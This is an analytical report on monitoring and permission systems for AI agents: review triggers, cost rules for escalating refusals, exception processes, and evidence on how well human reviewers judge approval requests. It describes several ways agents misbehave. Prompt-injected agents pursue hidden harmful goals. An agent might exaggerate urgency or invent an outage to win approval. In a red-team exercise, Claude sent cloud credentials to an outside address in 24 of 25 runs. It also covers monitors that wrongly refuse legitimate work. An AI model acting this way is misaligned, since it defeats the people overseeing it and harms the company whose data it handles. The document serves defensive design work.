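| Review every call | 2,000 | 8 | 83% |

Reviewing only the new calls removes nine tenths of the wrong refusals. Even if the model wrongly refused 32% of new calls, as it did with authorized actions in AmPermBench, there would be fewer than 8 wrong refusals a day instead of 24. A review took about three seconds in Wu and colleagues' experiments, so reviewing only the new calls would add a little over a minute of waiting a day, compared with nearly two hours for reviewing every call.

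The drawback is that a harmful call now has two chances to get through, because it can look familiar or the reviewing model can wrongly approve it. The common but unauthorized code push would never reach the reviewing model. A better trigger would therefore select calls that are new or that could do serious damage, such as those that delete data or send it outside the company. This would add few reviews, since most of the operations agent's calls only read logs and check services. A trigger can leave out a kind of action that turns out to matter, as happened with file edits in AmPermBench.

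The best evidence for selective review comes from *HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which treats the monitor as three adjustable parts. A trigger selects which actions to review, a reviewing model evaluates them, and a feedback component selects the feedback to send the agent afterwards. The researchers had another AI model test changes to each part separately, write a guide to what worked, and then improve the parts one at a time.

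The researchers first showed how badly an untuned monitor can perform. On AgentDyn, a set of everyday tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the tool results, an undefended agent completed 92.5% of its tasks and avoided 86.9% of the attacks. When a small reviewing model checked every step, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks. After tuning, the same model still stopped every attack, and the agent completed 94.7% of its tasks. Most of the initial drop in completed tasks therefore came from how the researchers had first used the model rather than from a limit on its ability.

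To see what the trigger contributed, the researchers removed it and tuned the rest on SHADE-Arena, a set of long tasks in which the agent's instructions include a hidden harmful goal. The share of tasks the agent completed without carrying out that goal fell from 50% to 36%. This is a difference of only about two tasks, since the benchmark has 17 and three were set aside for tuning. Removing the feedback component reduced the share to 15%.

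The tuning didn't transfer well between reviewing models. The researchers developed a guide with a stronger model, and it gave much worse results when they used it to tune a monitor built around the small one, at least on the two harder benchmarks. The stronger model could trace an instruction back through a long record to see who gave it, while the small one relied more on simple rules about which actions to check. A company that replaces its reviewing model should therefore expect to retune the monitor.

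HARDE's trigger sorted actions mainly by kind, for example by letting low-risk reads through and checking high-risk writes. It did not use frequency, so the argument for rarity as a trigger rests on an analogy with HARDE and on the arithmetic above. The analogy seems sound, because a trigger only has to pick out calls worth checking. If the monitor flags the restore as new, the reviewing model can still approve it when it has the engineer's request or independent evidence that the database is down.

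## When should a refusal become a question to a person?

A reviewing model will still refuse some legitimate actions, and sometimes a person should decide instead. But a person's time costs money, and the agent may get nothing done while it waits for an answer. If the operations agent's monitor turned its 24 wrong refusals a day into questions, someone would have to answer one every hour on average, day and night. The company needs a rule for which refusals to send to a person.

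### The cost of each choice

Research on pattern recognition supplies such a rule. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a program that sorts items into classes should decline to decide. Researchers call this the reject option, though "reject" here means passing a case on, not refusing an action.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the program should decline whenever the probability of one class lies between c and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure. If the penalty for declining is too high, the program would do better to answer every time, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021).

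A monitor's two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Let p be the chance that an action is bad, H the harm if a bad action runs, B the cost of refusing a good one, and A the cost of asking a person. If the person always decides correctly, the average costs are:

- allow the action: p × H
- refuse it: (1 − p) × B
- ask: A

Asking is cheaper than allowing if p is above A/H. It is cheaper than refusing if p is below 1 − A/B. So the monitor should ask when

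A/H < p < 1 − A/B.

If both errors cost 1, this is Chow's rule with A in place of c.

Suppose the certificate that secures the company's website expires tonight, and the operations agent wants to replace it by a method it has never used. Asking takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, so A is $20. A hijacked agent could install an attacker's certificate, which would cost $50,000. Refusing a legitimate replacement would turn customers away until morning, which would cost $2,000. The monitor should then ask if p, the probability of harm, is between 0.0004 and 0.99. It doesn't need a precise estimate of p, because it should ask at a 1% chance of harm and at a 60% chance.

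If nobody is available to ask, the monitor should refuse when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B. This happens when p is above B/(H + B), which is 3.8% in this example.

Most of the operations agent's wrong refusals cost only about $5. For those calls, a $20 question isn't worthwhile at any value of p, so the monitor should refuse without asking. Letting a refused call through would be worse, costing about $330 on average, because about 0.66% of refused calls are harmful and each harmful one costs $50,000.

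The agent often has the best information about how urgent an action is, and it could exaggerate. Under this rule, exaggerating B could raise the upper limit enough to turn a refusal into a question. It wouldn't let the agent act without asking, because the lower limit, A/H, doesn't depend on B.

The least reliable input is the probability estimate, p. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule is not the best rule if the probability estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. A company could similarly set separate limits for reading, restarting and overwriting, and ask a person more readily about the kinds of action whose estimates it trusts least.

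### A reviewer who approves too much

The formula assumes that the person never errs. Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly approves a share w of bad actions but never refuses a good one. Asking then costs A + p × w × H, and the monitor should ask when

A / ((1 − w) × H) < p < (B − A) / (B + w × H).

The next table shows the limits for the certificate.

| Share of bad actions the reviewer approves | Ask if p is above | and below |
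|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.044% | 28% |
| 50% | 0.08% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 4.2% |

A reviewer who approves 90% of bad actions raises the lower limit tenfold, because the company pays for ten questions to get the benefit of one. The upper limit also falls, which matters more. If an action has a 10% chance of being bad, refusing it costs $1,800 on average and asking this reviewer costs $4,520, so the monitor should refuse without asking.

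The bottom row is realistic. In a test by Anthropic, paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands the company planted among their permission prompts. An agent that exaggerates the urgency can turn a refusal into a question to such a reviewer, who will usually approve the action.

### Who decides, and what if nobody answers?

Companies have built several kinds of exception process. They differ in who decides, how quickly, and what happens by default.

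| Design | Who decides | How fast | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before acting | A person | Minutes to hours | The action waits or expires |
| Refuse, and call a person after repeated refusals | The monitor, then a person | Seconds, then minutes to hours | The refusal stands |
| Send the action to a second model | The model | Seconds | The action doesn't run |
| Delay the action | Anyone who objects in time | A set delay | The action runs |
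| Emergency access with a later audit | Whoever needs the access | Immediately | The action has already run |
| No exceptions | Whoever set the boundary | Immediately | The refusal stands |

A single system can offer several responses to a refusal. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a permission system for agents with four modes for denied access. In "Ask" mode, the agent requests the missing permission from the user. In "Skip" mode, it suggests a way to avoid the forbidden resource or asks how to proceed. In "Infer" mode, a language model drafts the permission and the user confirms it. "YOLO" mode grants the drafted permission automatically and only logs it. Instructions to the agent set the mode, but separate software enforces the denial, so an agent that ignores its mode still can't bypass the denial.

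According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, can by default read and edit files and run commands freely inside its working folder, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Users can have it ask before everything except known safe reads, or turn questions off. They can also allow some kinds of question and automatically reject the rest. This last option would suit the operations agent, which could ask about recovery commands and have its other requests rejected automatically.

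The main drawback of asking a person is the wait. Anthropic's *user input* guide describes how a program can put off the decision, shut down, and resume the saved session when the person has answered. The system in *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026), which handles work orders for chains of shops, lets the agent carry on with other tasks in the meantime. It saves the blocked call and notifies the agent when someone approves or rejects the call.

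Pan and Hou use risk to decide which tool calls need approval. Each tool has a base risk level from low to critical. The system raises it by one level if, for example, the call affects more than ten items or can't be undone, and lowers it if the call affects a single item. Calls that end up at high or critical need approval. A database restore would easily qualify, even the hundredth time, because rarity doesn't affect the risk level. Over four weeks, the system unnecessarily escalated 23 of 1,247 calls that changed something.

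When Claude Code's auto mode refuses an action, it first tells the agent to look for a safer way instead of asking the user. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent refusals. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops deciding by itself and asks the user. It resumes when the user approves the next action.

An unattended run has no user to ask. Anthropic's original design ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the action stays refused and the agent keeps working. This allows the rest of a long job to continue, but without a stopped run to alert them, people may not notice that the restore never happened.

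Counting refusals is a sensible way to catch an agent that keeps trying after being refused. Auto mode's published rate of wrong refusals is 0.4% per call, so if errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million sequences of three calls. A run of three therefore suggests either a misbehaving agent or an unfamiliar legitimate job, and a person should review it in either case.

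But a count of refusals doesn't show how much each one matters. If the operations agent had these limits, its 24 trivial refusals a day would lead to a call to an engineer about once a day. If it tried the restore once, was refused and went back to reading logs, nobody would get a call. The company should let a single refusal trigger a question when that refusal could do serious harm.

There is also some indirect evidence against counting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* simulated different ways of responding to alarms about possible hackers. A simple rule for how long to wait before responding did better than "m-strike" policies, which respond after a set number of alarms. But waiting in that study means letting the suspected user carry on, so the result is little help with an action that nobody can undo.

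Codex can send its approval requests to a second agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that acting and reviewing should be separate roles because training pushes the main agent to finish the task, and it may treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

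Trębacz and colleagues give what they call an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the permitted area. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person after the other three, so people answered 3 questions instead of 720.

The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, needs sufficient authorization from the user to approve high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* page, it also sees the results of the agent's tool calls, so it could read the errors from the dead database. Auto mode mostly withholds those results.

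After a denial, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative and must otherwise stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. If a review times out, the action doesn't run either, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. This distinction is useful because the agent should try again after a timeout but not after a denial.

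A model's review takes very little computing, but its wrong refusals can be expensive. If it wrongly refuses 1% of good actions and each wrong refusal costs $2,000, those refusals cost an average of $20 per good action reviewed, as much as asking the engineer. So a model should make the final decision only where a wrong refusal costs little, and a person should be able to see its other refusals quickly.

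A monitor can also hold an unusual action for a while and run it unless someone objects. Somayaji and Forrest proposed this for computer programs in 2000, and Somayaji's Linux extension implemented it. A delay suits a monitor with many false alarms, because most legitimate work still succeeds after a short pause.

Suppose the delay starts at one second and doubles with each unfamiliar call. A restore with four unfamiliar steps would be delayed 15 seconds, while an agent that made ten unfamiliar calls would be delayed 17 minutes, enough time for an engineer to look. The delay needs a cap, because without one the 40 unfamiliar calls in the outage example would take about 35,000 years.

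The weakness of delaying an action is that it runs by default, so a harmful action goes through if everyone is asleep. Claude Code does the opposite for commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In auto mode, the terminal shows a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further commands of this kind immediately. Denying by default is right for deleting a home directory, but when a restore needs approval at 3 a.m., it keeps the company offline until morning.

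Emergency or "break-glass" access lets someone override a restriction immediately and explain afterwards. Hospitals use it so that doctors can open records they normally can't see. The nearest equivalent for agents in *AC4A* is YOLO mode. Sharma and Grossman warn that this mode provides no security beyond its log, and recommend it only for experiments or where an audit is enough.

The formula shows when emergency access makes sense, as long as A includes the cost of waiting. Suppose a harmful overwrite of the production database would cost $500,000. The average refused call has a 0.66% chance of causing harm, so if the restore carries the same risk, allowing it has an expected cost of $3,300. The outage costs about $830 a minute, so waiting for an engineer costs more than allowing the restore after about four minutes.

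But that 0.66% is an average over all refused calls, and most of them are much less dangerous than overwriting a database. If the chance is 5% for this call, waiting half an hour is justified. The monitor should also independently confirm the outage, because once it considers the harm from waiting, an agent can invent an outage to make the delay look too harmful and get permission without anyone being asked.

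An audit can't restore deleted data. It deters people because they may lose their jobs, but that risk doesn't deter a hijacked agent. It therefore seems better to give the emergency override to the engineer on call, or to limit the agent's override to a few recovery steps that it can undo. The audit can be partly automated. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an AI system that investigates alerts about unusual behaviour by Codex. The system reads the original request, the agent's actions and the approval decisions, and helps the security team distinguish expected behaviour from honest mistakes and real threats.

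The first version of Claude Cowork had no component that could grant an exception. This spared office workers a technical decision and also removed a security risk. In Claude Code, a program outside the sealed-off area decides which commands may run without restrictions, and Anthropic points out that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead it to grant that permission.

Anthropic later moved the part of Cowork that runs the agent out of the virtual machine, because any failure while the machine was starting made the whole product unusable. Commands still run inside the virtual machine, under the same limits on files and network, but if it fails to start, the agent can now reply to the user and help fix the fault. An operations agent should likewise be able to report that it is stuck, even if no one can relax its limits.

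### When the route to permission is blocked too

An exception process fails if the monitor also blocks the request for an exception. *Permission for this action was denied*, a Japanese post by claudehowto (2026), summarizes a problem with Claude Code that a user reported on GitHub. In a session without an interactive prompt, auto mode reportedly refused an action and then also blocked the way to grant permission for it, even though the user stated plainly that the action was authorized.

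The same post cites another user, who reported that Claude Code had shortened a long session's history under an internal instruction not to call any tools while doing so. Auto mode apparently treated that instruction as a limit set by the user and refused legitimate calls afterwards. Both accounts come from the users themselves, and neither establishes how often such incidents happen.

Claude Code deliberately creates dead ends in its "don't ask" mode for automated jobs, which denies every action that would normally lead to a question. It also denies the agent's tool for asking the user questions, so that the session never waits. This works well for a job with a fixed list of steps, such as running a test suite. But an operations agent in this mode could neither restore the database nor ask anyone to do it.

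In Codex, the user can select a denied action and approve it for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Both this route and leaving auto mode in Claude Code require a user to be present.

An unattended agent's request should go through a channel the monitor can't block, such as a message to the engineer on call. That channel should carry only a fixed form to fixed recipients, or a hijacked agent could use it to send data out. The company can test the channel by having the agent attempt a harmless forbidden action at night and checking whether a person hears about it.

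### What an exception request should contain

A message that reads "Permission needed to run command" doesn't give an engineer enough information to decide whether to approve it. A useful request covers five things.

| The request states | In the restore example |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Load last night's 2 a.m. backup from the offsite store into the production customer database |
| Why the task needs it | The database stopped responding at 2:40 a.m. and its files are gone |
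| What the agent has tried | Two restarts, and a switch to the standby copy, which is also gone |
| How to undo it | The agent will first save what is left of the database, and can put it back in 20 minutes |
| When permission ends | After one run, at 4 a.m., or when the database responds again, whichever comes first |

The monitor should copy the exact action from the blocked call, because the agent's description may be wrong. Pan and Hou's system saves the call with all its arguments and runs the saved copy after approval, so the agent can't change the call in the meantime. In *AC4A*, each permission specifies a resource and an operation, such as reading the calendar for July 2026, and after a denial the system works out which part is missing. If an agent needs two months and already has one, the user sees a request for only the missing month.

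The agent has to supply the reasons, so the monitor should mark the ones it has checked, such as a claim that the database is down. The monitor probably can't confirm that the agent tried everything sensible.

The undo step often matters more than the explanation. If the agent saves the remaining files first, a mistaken restore wastes 20 minutes instead of destroying the company's data. This lowers H in the formula, which can make it reasonable to approve an action even when some doubt remains. Pan and Hou's tools can also preview what a call would change before anyone approves it.

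The time limit guards against stale approvals. Suppose an engineer restores the database by hand at 3:30 a.m. and a colleague approves the agent's request at 8. Without the limit, the saved call would overwrite four and a half hours of new orders.

A refusal also needs a reason. Pan and Hou pass the reviewer's explanation back to the agent. If the engineer writes, "Use the backup from midnight because the later one is damaged," the agent can submit a better request. In most sessions, auto mode gives the agent only the name of the rule that the action matched, such as data exfiltration. That gives an attacker less information to exploit, but it also tells an honest agent less about what would be acceptable.

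### Why one approval should not become a rule

After approving one restore, the engineer may not want to be asked again, and many people make that choice. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule by June 2026 that allows some shell commands without asking. While 5% allowed every command, another 43% had a rule allowing an entire programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. OpenAI found a sizable minority of its own staff doing the same in Codex. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with no restrictions.

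A person approves a command for a particular situation, but a rule based on that approval usually records only the command. Restoring the database was right when the data was gone, but running the same command a week later, on a healthy database, would delete a week of orders. A hijacked agent could also use the rule without anyone noticing, since the monitor would no longer refer the command to a person.

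Standing permissions are also hard to withdraw. In *AC4A*, a user may grant access to October and then to the whole year. If the user later removes the October permission, the agent can still access October because the permission for the year covers it.

Under the formula, a standing rule is safe once p falls below A/H, the point where asking stops being worthwhile. In the certificate example, that is 0.04%. If a company has approved n actions of one kind and none was bad, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad actions, p, is below about 3/n. It would need about 7,500 such approvals to show that p is below 0.04%. A single approval shows almost nothing, and Anthropic writes that "one approval isn't a pattern" when explaining auto mode's mistakes.

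Each unnecessary question makes people less attentive to the next one, so banning standing rules would make them worse reviewers. Both companies therefore permit narrow rules. OpenAI recommends allowing a specific command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of every command that starts with "python". In auto mode, the user's approval covers one named action unless the user explicitly makes it permanent. Telling the agent "you can force-push" is too vague to count because it doesn't name the branch the agent would overwrite.

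A restore will never build up thousands of approvals, so a standing rule for it has to depend on conditions the monitor can check. The company could allow one restore a day from the trusted backup store, but only after the monitor has found the database unresponsive for five minutes and the agent has saved the remaining files. The same command on a healthy database would still lead to a question to a person.

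## Do people decide exceptions well?

An exception request protects the company only if the engineer who reads it can tell a good request from a bad one. The evidence is mostly discouraging. People approve most requests, including some for actions they had said they would never allow. They seem to do better when they can check the facts themselves, as air traffic controllers do on a radar screen.

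### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests and attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. By August 2026, users were accepting 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous requests and never refuses a good one approves 99.91% of all requests. A reviewer who approves everything unread approves 100%. Their approval rates are nearly identical, even though only the first reviewer stops any dangerous requests. If dangerous requests are that rare, users who reject 3% or 7% of requests must be rejecting mostly harmless commands, perhaps because they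 want the work done another way.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of requests to run a particular action. So they do read some of what they are asked to approve. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with, and a user can reject a safe plan because it is the wrong design. Anthropic also found that about 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

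The experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence, because it measured how people responded to requests that were certainly bad. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so part of the drop could reflect differences between the testers who reached 50 requests and the rest.

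Even if fatigue caused most of the drop, it explains only a small part of the failure, because 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early on. They may have been less careful because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. They may also have trusted the agent or not understood the command. A company that sends its engineers fewer requests should therefore expect some improvement, but not careful review.

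The same data suggest that a person adds little as a second check behind a model. Auto mode missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would raise the share of planted commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have refused about 16 of the missed commands if their mistakes were unrelated to auto mode's, so those commands were apparently harder for people to catch too.

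Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in and another model graded the harm. All of these figures come from Anthropic's explanation of why it was making auto mode the default.

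### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than newer users, but they also interrupt the agent more. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which summarizes an Anthropic study of usage data, people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, attributes both differences to a shift in strategy, from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

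Users who have turned off approval prompts can object only by interrupting the agent, while those who approve every action can refuse the next one and have little need to interrupt. The rise in interruptions therefore doesn't show that experienced users are more vigilant. Anthropic itself considers the newer strategy of interrupting fallible, because the user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice that the agent is going wrong, and this gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

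Interrupting an agent works well enough when it is editing code that can be recovered from version control. It is a poor safeguard for a database restore, which may overwrite the newest orders before anyone notices.

### People's own rules blocked less

Perhaps people would decide better in advance, when no agent is waiting for an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11, and the other 7, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

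One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had decided beforehand which actions needed a person's approval. Before the day began, the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
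|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After Yan adjusted for the particular actions and their order, people's own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did. The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than the model's review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group, so the groups that blocked more overreach did not do it by blocking everything.

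The rules had so little effect because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Some of the high approval rate in the last column is a selection effect. People who chose "never" for private information weren't asked about it, so those who answered were more permissive. But selection can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked automatically. Yan also added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment. Among the 94 people from the original assignment, the gap between setting their own rules and approving each action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

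A more basic objection is that approving these actions may not have been a mistake. If a traveller agrees to buy a lounge pass, the agent has permission to buy it. The objection is strongest for a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the first group approved. Excluding that call, the first group still approved about a third of the overreaching actions, and the group with its own rules approved about 61%.

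More troublingly, participants approved 24 of 56 requests for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Yan had asked them about sample actions before the simulated day, and the requests came later under an "ask" rule. Participants may have changed their minds on seeing the details, which is the purpose of asking, or they may have just gone along with the assistant. Yan did not collect their reasons.

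The middle column gives reason to doubt that better filtering will fix human review. The model sent this group all seven overreaching actions and only three of the required ones, so 70% of the group's questions concerned overreach, compared with 39% for people who reviewed every action. The group also spent more time on each question, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but approved slightly more of the overreach. Nobody told its members that most of their questions deserved a "no", and they apparently did not notice.

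The experiment was short, the participants earned $10, and no one's real money or messages were at risk. It also compared complete designs, so it can't show that writing the rules caused people to approve more. But an "ask" rule would settle little for the operations agent too. If the company writes "ask before overwriting a database", an engineer still has to decide at 3 a.m. whether to allow it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, with no reliable differences between the groups, so the company can't rely on its engineers to notice a weak design.

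### Crying wolf in the laboratory and in the control room

Psychologists studied unreliable alarms long before AI agents existed. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) distinguished two kinds of trust: compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent. One might expect false alarms to damage only compliance and missed problems only reliance.

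Thirty-two undergraduates did a tracking task while monitoring a system for failures, with an automatic aid to warn them. When the aid missed failures, the students mainly became less willing to trust that all was well when it gave no warning. False alarms reduced that trust and also their trust in the warnings themselves, and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

In the operations agent's case, an engineer who has lost compliance approves refused calls without checking them. An engineer who has lost reliance starts checking calls that the monitor allowed, which leaves less time to check the refusals. A monitor that makes about 150 wrong refusals for every right one seems likely to cause both losses.

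A study of real air traffic control operations had more reassuring results. Air traffic control systems warn when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined flight tracks and controllers' behaviour around 495 of these warnings. They judged 45% to be false, with a range of 28% to 58% between control centres.

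Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that false warnings led controllers to ignore true ones or react to them late. Controllers at the centres with the most false warnings did leave more warnings unanswered, but in many cases they had already changed an aircraft's course before the warning sounded.

The most likely reason for the difference is that controllers don't depend on the warning. They watch the aircraft all day and can usually see a conflict developing, so they can dismiss a false warning with a glance. The students had to neglect one task to check the other. The field study has weaknesses too, since busy and quiet centres may differ in more than their false warnings, but it is still a better guide than the laboratory to what trained people do when mistakes matter.

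Unfortunately, most reviewers of agents are more like the students. An engineer woken by a request hasn't been watching the database and has to interrupt their sleep to look into it. The controllers also coped with warnings that were right about half the time. Nothing in the study suggests they would cope with warnings that were right less than 1% of the time, and some security analysts report rates close to that.

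### When emergency access becomes routine

People who can grant their own exceptions may do so often, as with emergency access to patient records. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) found that staff using a records system in central Norway had used the exception mechanism to override normal limits for 54% of the patients whose records they opened.

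Røstad and Edsberg concluded that emergency access was used too often and too widely to count as exceptional. Auditing was supposed to make this access safe, but the log contained too many overrides for anyone to search it for misuse. If an employee opened a neighbour's record out of curiosity, the entry would look like thousands of legitimate ones.

High use of overrides doesn't mean the staff were careless. Patients move between wards and doctors cover for one another, so the ordinary permissions probably didn't match the work. If so, most overrides were good decisions by the staff, and the hospitals' mistake was to leave the permissions unchanged.

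Individual air traffic controllers and doctors may decide sensibly despite a badly tuned system, but a log of overrides is useful only if overrides are rare. A company should therefore count its exceptions by kind. If engineers grant the same exception every week, the company should change the baseline or write a narrow rule for it, and keep the exception process for cases like the restore.

### Hearing the case from the agent

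An engineer who reviews an exception request usually learns about the case from the agent that made it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial that shows how much influence this gives the agent. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical task, in which they advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members.

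The work involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options, followed by the recommendation itself. One example in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) is the choice between crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar spent. For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option but had instructions to switch if the data clearly supported the other one. Participants did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

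*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

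Many participants may have had no opinion until the agent supplied one. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when participants had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, 60% switched.

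The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. The agent's preference shifted it by 17 points, which could have been chance (p = 0.069). However, the preferences the coin had assigned to the agent alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent that gets its way on smaller decisions may not need to argue for its preferred final recommendation.

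These were judgment calls without a right answer, so following the agent wasn't an error. Participants who used the agent also did better work in other respects. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The trial also used a single task with invented data. Whether to restore a database usually has a right answer, and an engineer can often find it, so 86% probably overestimates how often an agent could talk an engineer into a bad restore. But the agent in the trial was honest, and a hijacked agent could lie about the outage.

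Experience, training and trust in AI did not reliably protect the participants. Older studies had similar results. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents with seven to nine years of experience valued houses from listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced them as much as it influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgment. In another study, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers got worse at finding difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

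When an agent requests an exception, the main danger is that the engineer adopts the agent's account without checking it. If the agent reports that the database is gone and a restore is urgent, the engineer may approve the request and sincerely record the same claims in the log. Anyone who audits the decision later will find an entry that looks like independent confirmation but only repeats the agent's report.

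People can also pass an attacker's instructions on to the agent. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The employee ran the prompt, which told Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. In 25 repeat runs, Claude did so 24 times.

### What helps people decide better

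Sending people fewer requests is the simplest improvement and often the cheapest. When Anthropic let Claude Code run inside a sandbox, which allows changes in the working folder but blocks network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. The operations agent's company could get a similar reduction by having a reviewing model check the flagged calls first. At the error rates assumed earlier for that model, engineers would get about 2.5 questions a day instead of 24, and about 1 in 19 would concern a harmful call instead of 1 in 150.

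The experiment with planted commands suggests that this would help somewhat, but Yan's second group shows that people don't automatically become stricter when the questions get more serious. The company should tell engineers how often each kind of request turns out to be bad. It could also plant harmless test requests that deserve refusal and count how many of them engineers approve. That would measure review quality directly, which an approval rate can't do.

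Requests should describe consequences in ordinary words. "This replaces the live customer database with the copy from 2 a.m., and orders placed since then will be lost" is much easier to judge than the command that does it. Yan's participants all read plain descriptions that included the recipient or the amount of money, and those who judged every action blocked 60% of the overreach. Anthropic's testers, who saw a command, refused 13.6%. The people, the tasks and the share of bad requests differed too much for a direct comparison, but plain descriptions plausibly help people catch overreach.

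Plain language doesn't help if the description is wrong. Yan also built a classifier that uses a language model to sort software tools by their consequences, based on each tool's name and published description. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each kind of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered. Where possible, a description should combine fixed text, written by a person for each kind of call, with details copied from the call itself.

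Engineers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For the restore, the monitor can attach its own check of the database, a graph of failed orders, and the backup's date and size. The engineer can then look at the situation instead of the alarm, as the controllers did. This evidence matters more than a longer explanation from the agent, which would give the agent more opportunity to persuade the engineer.

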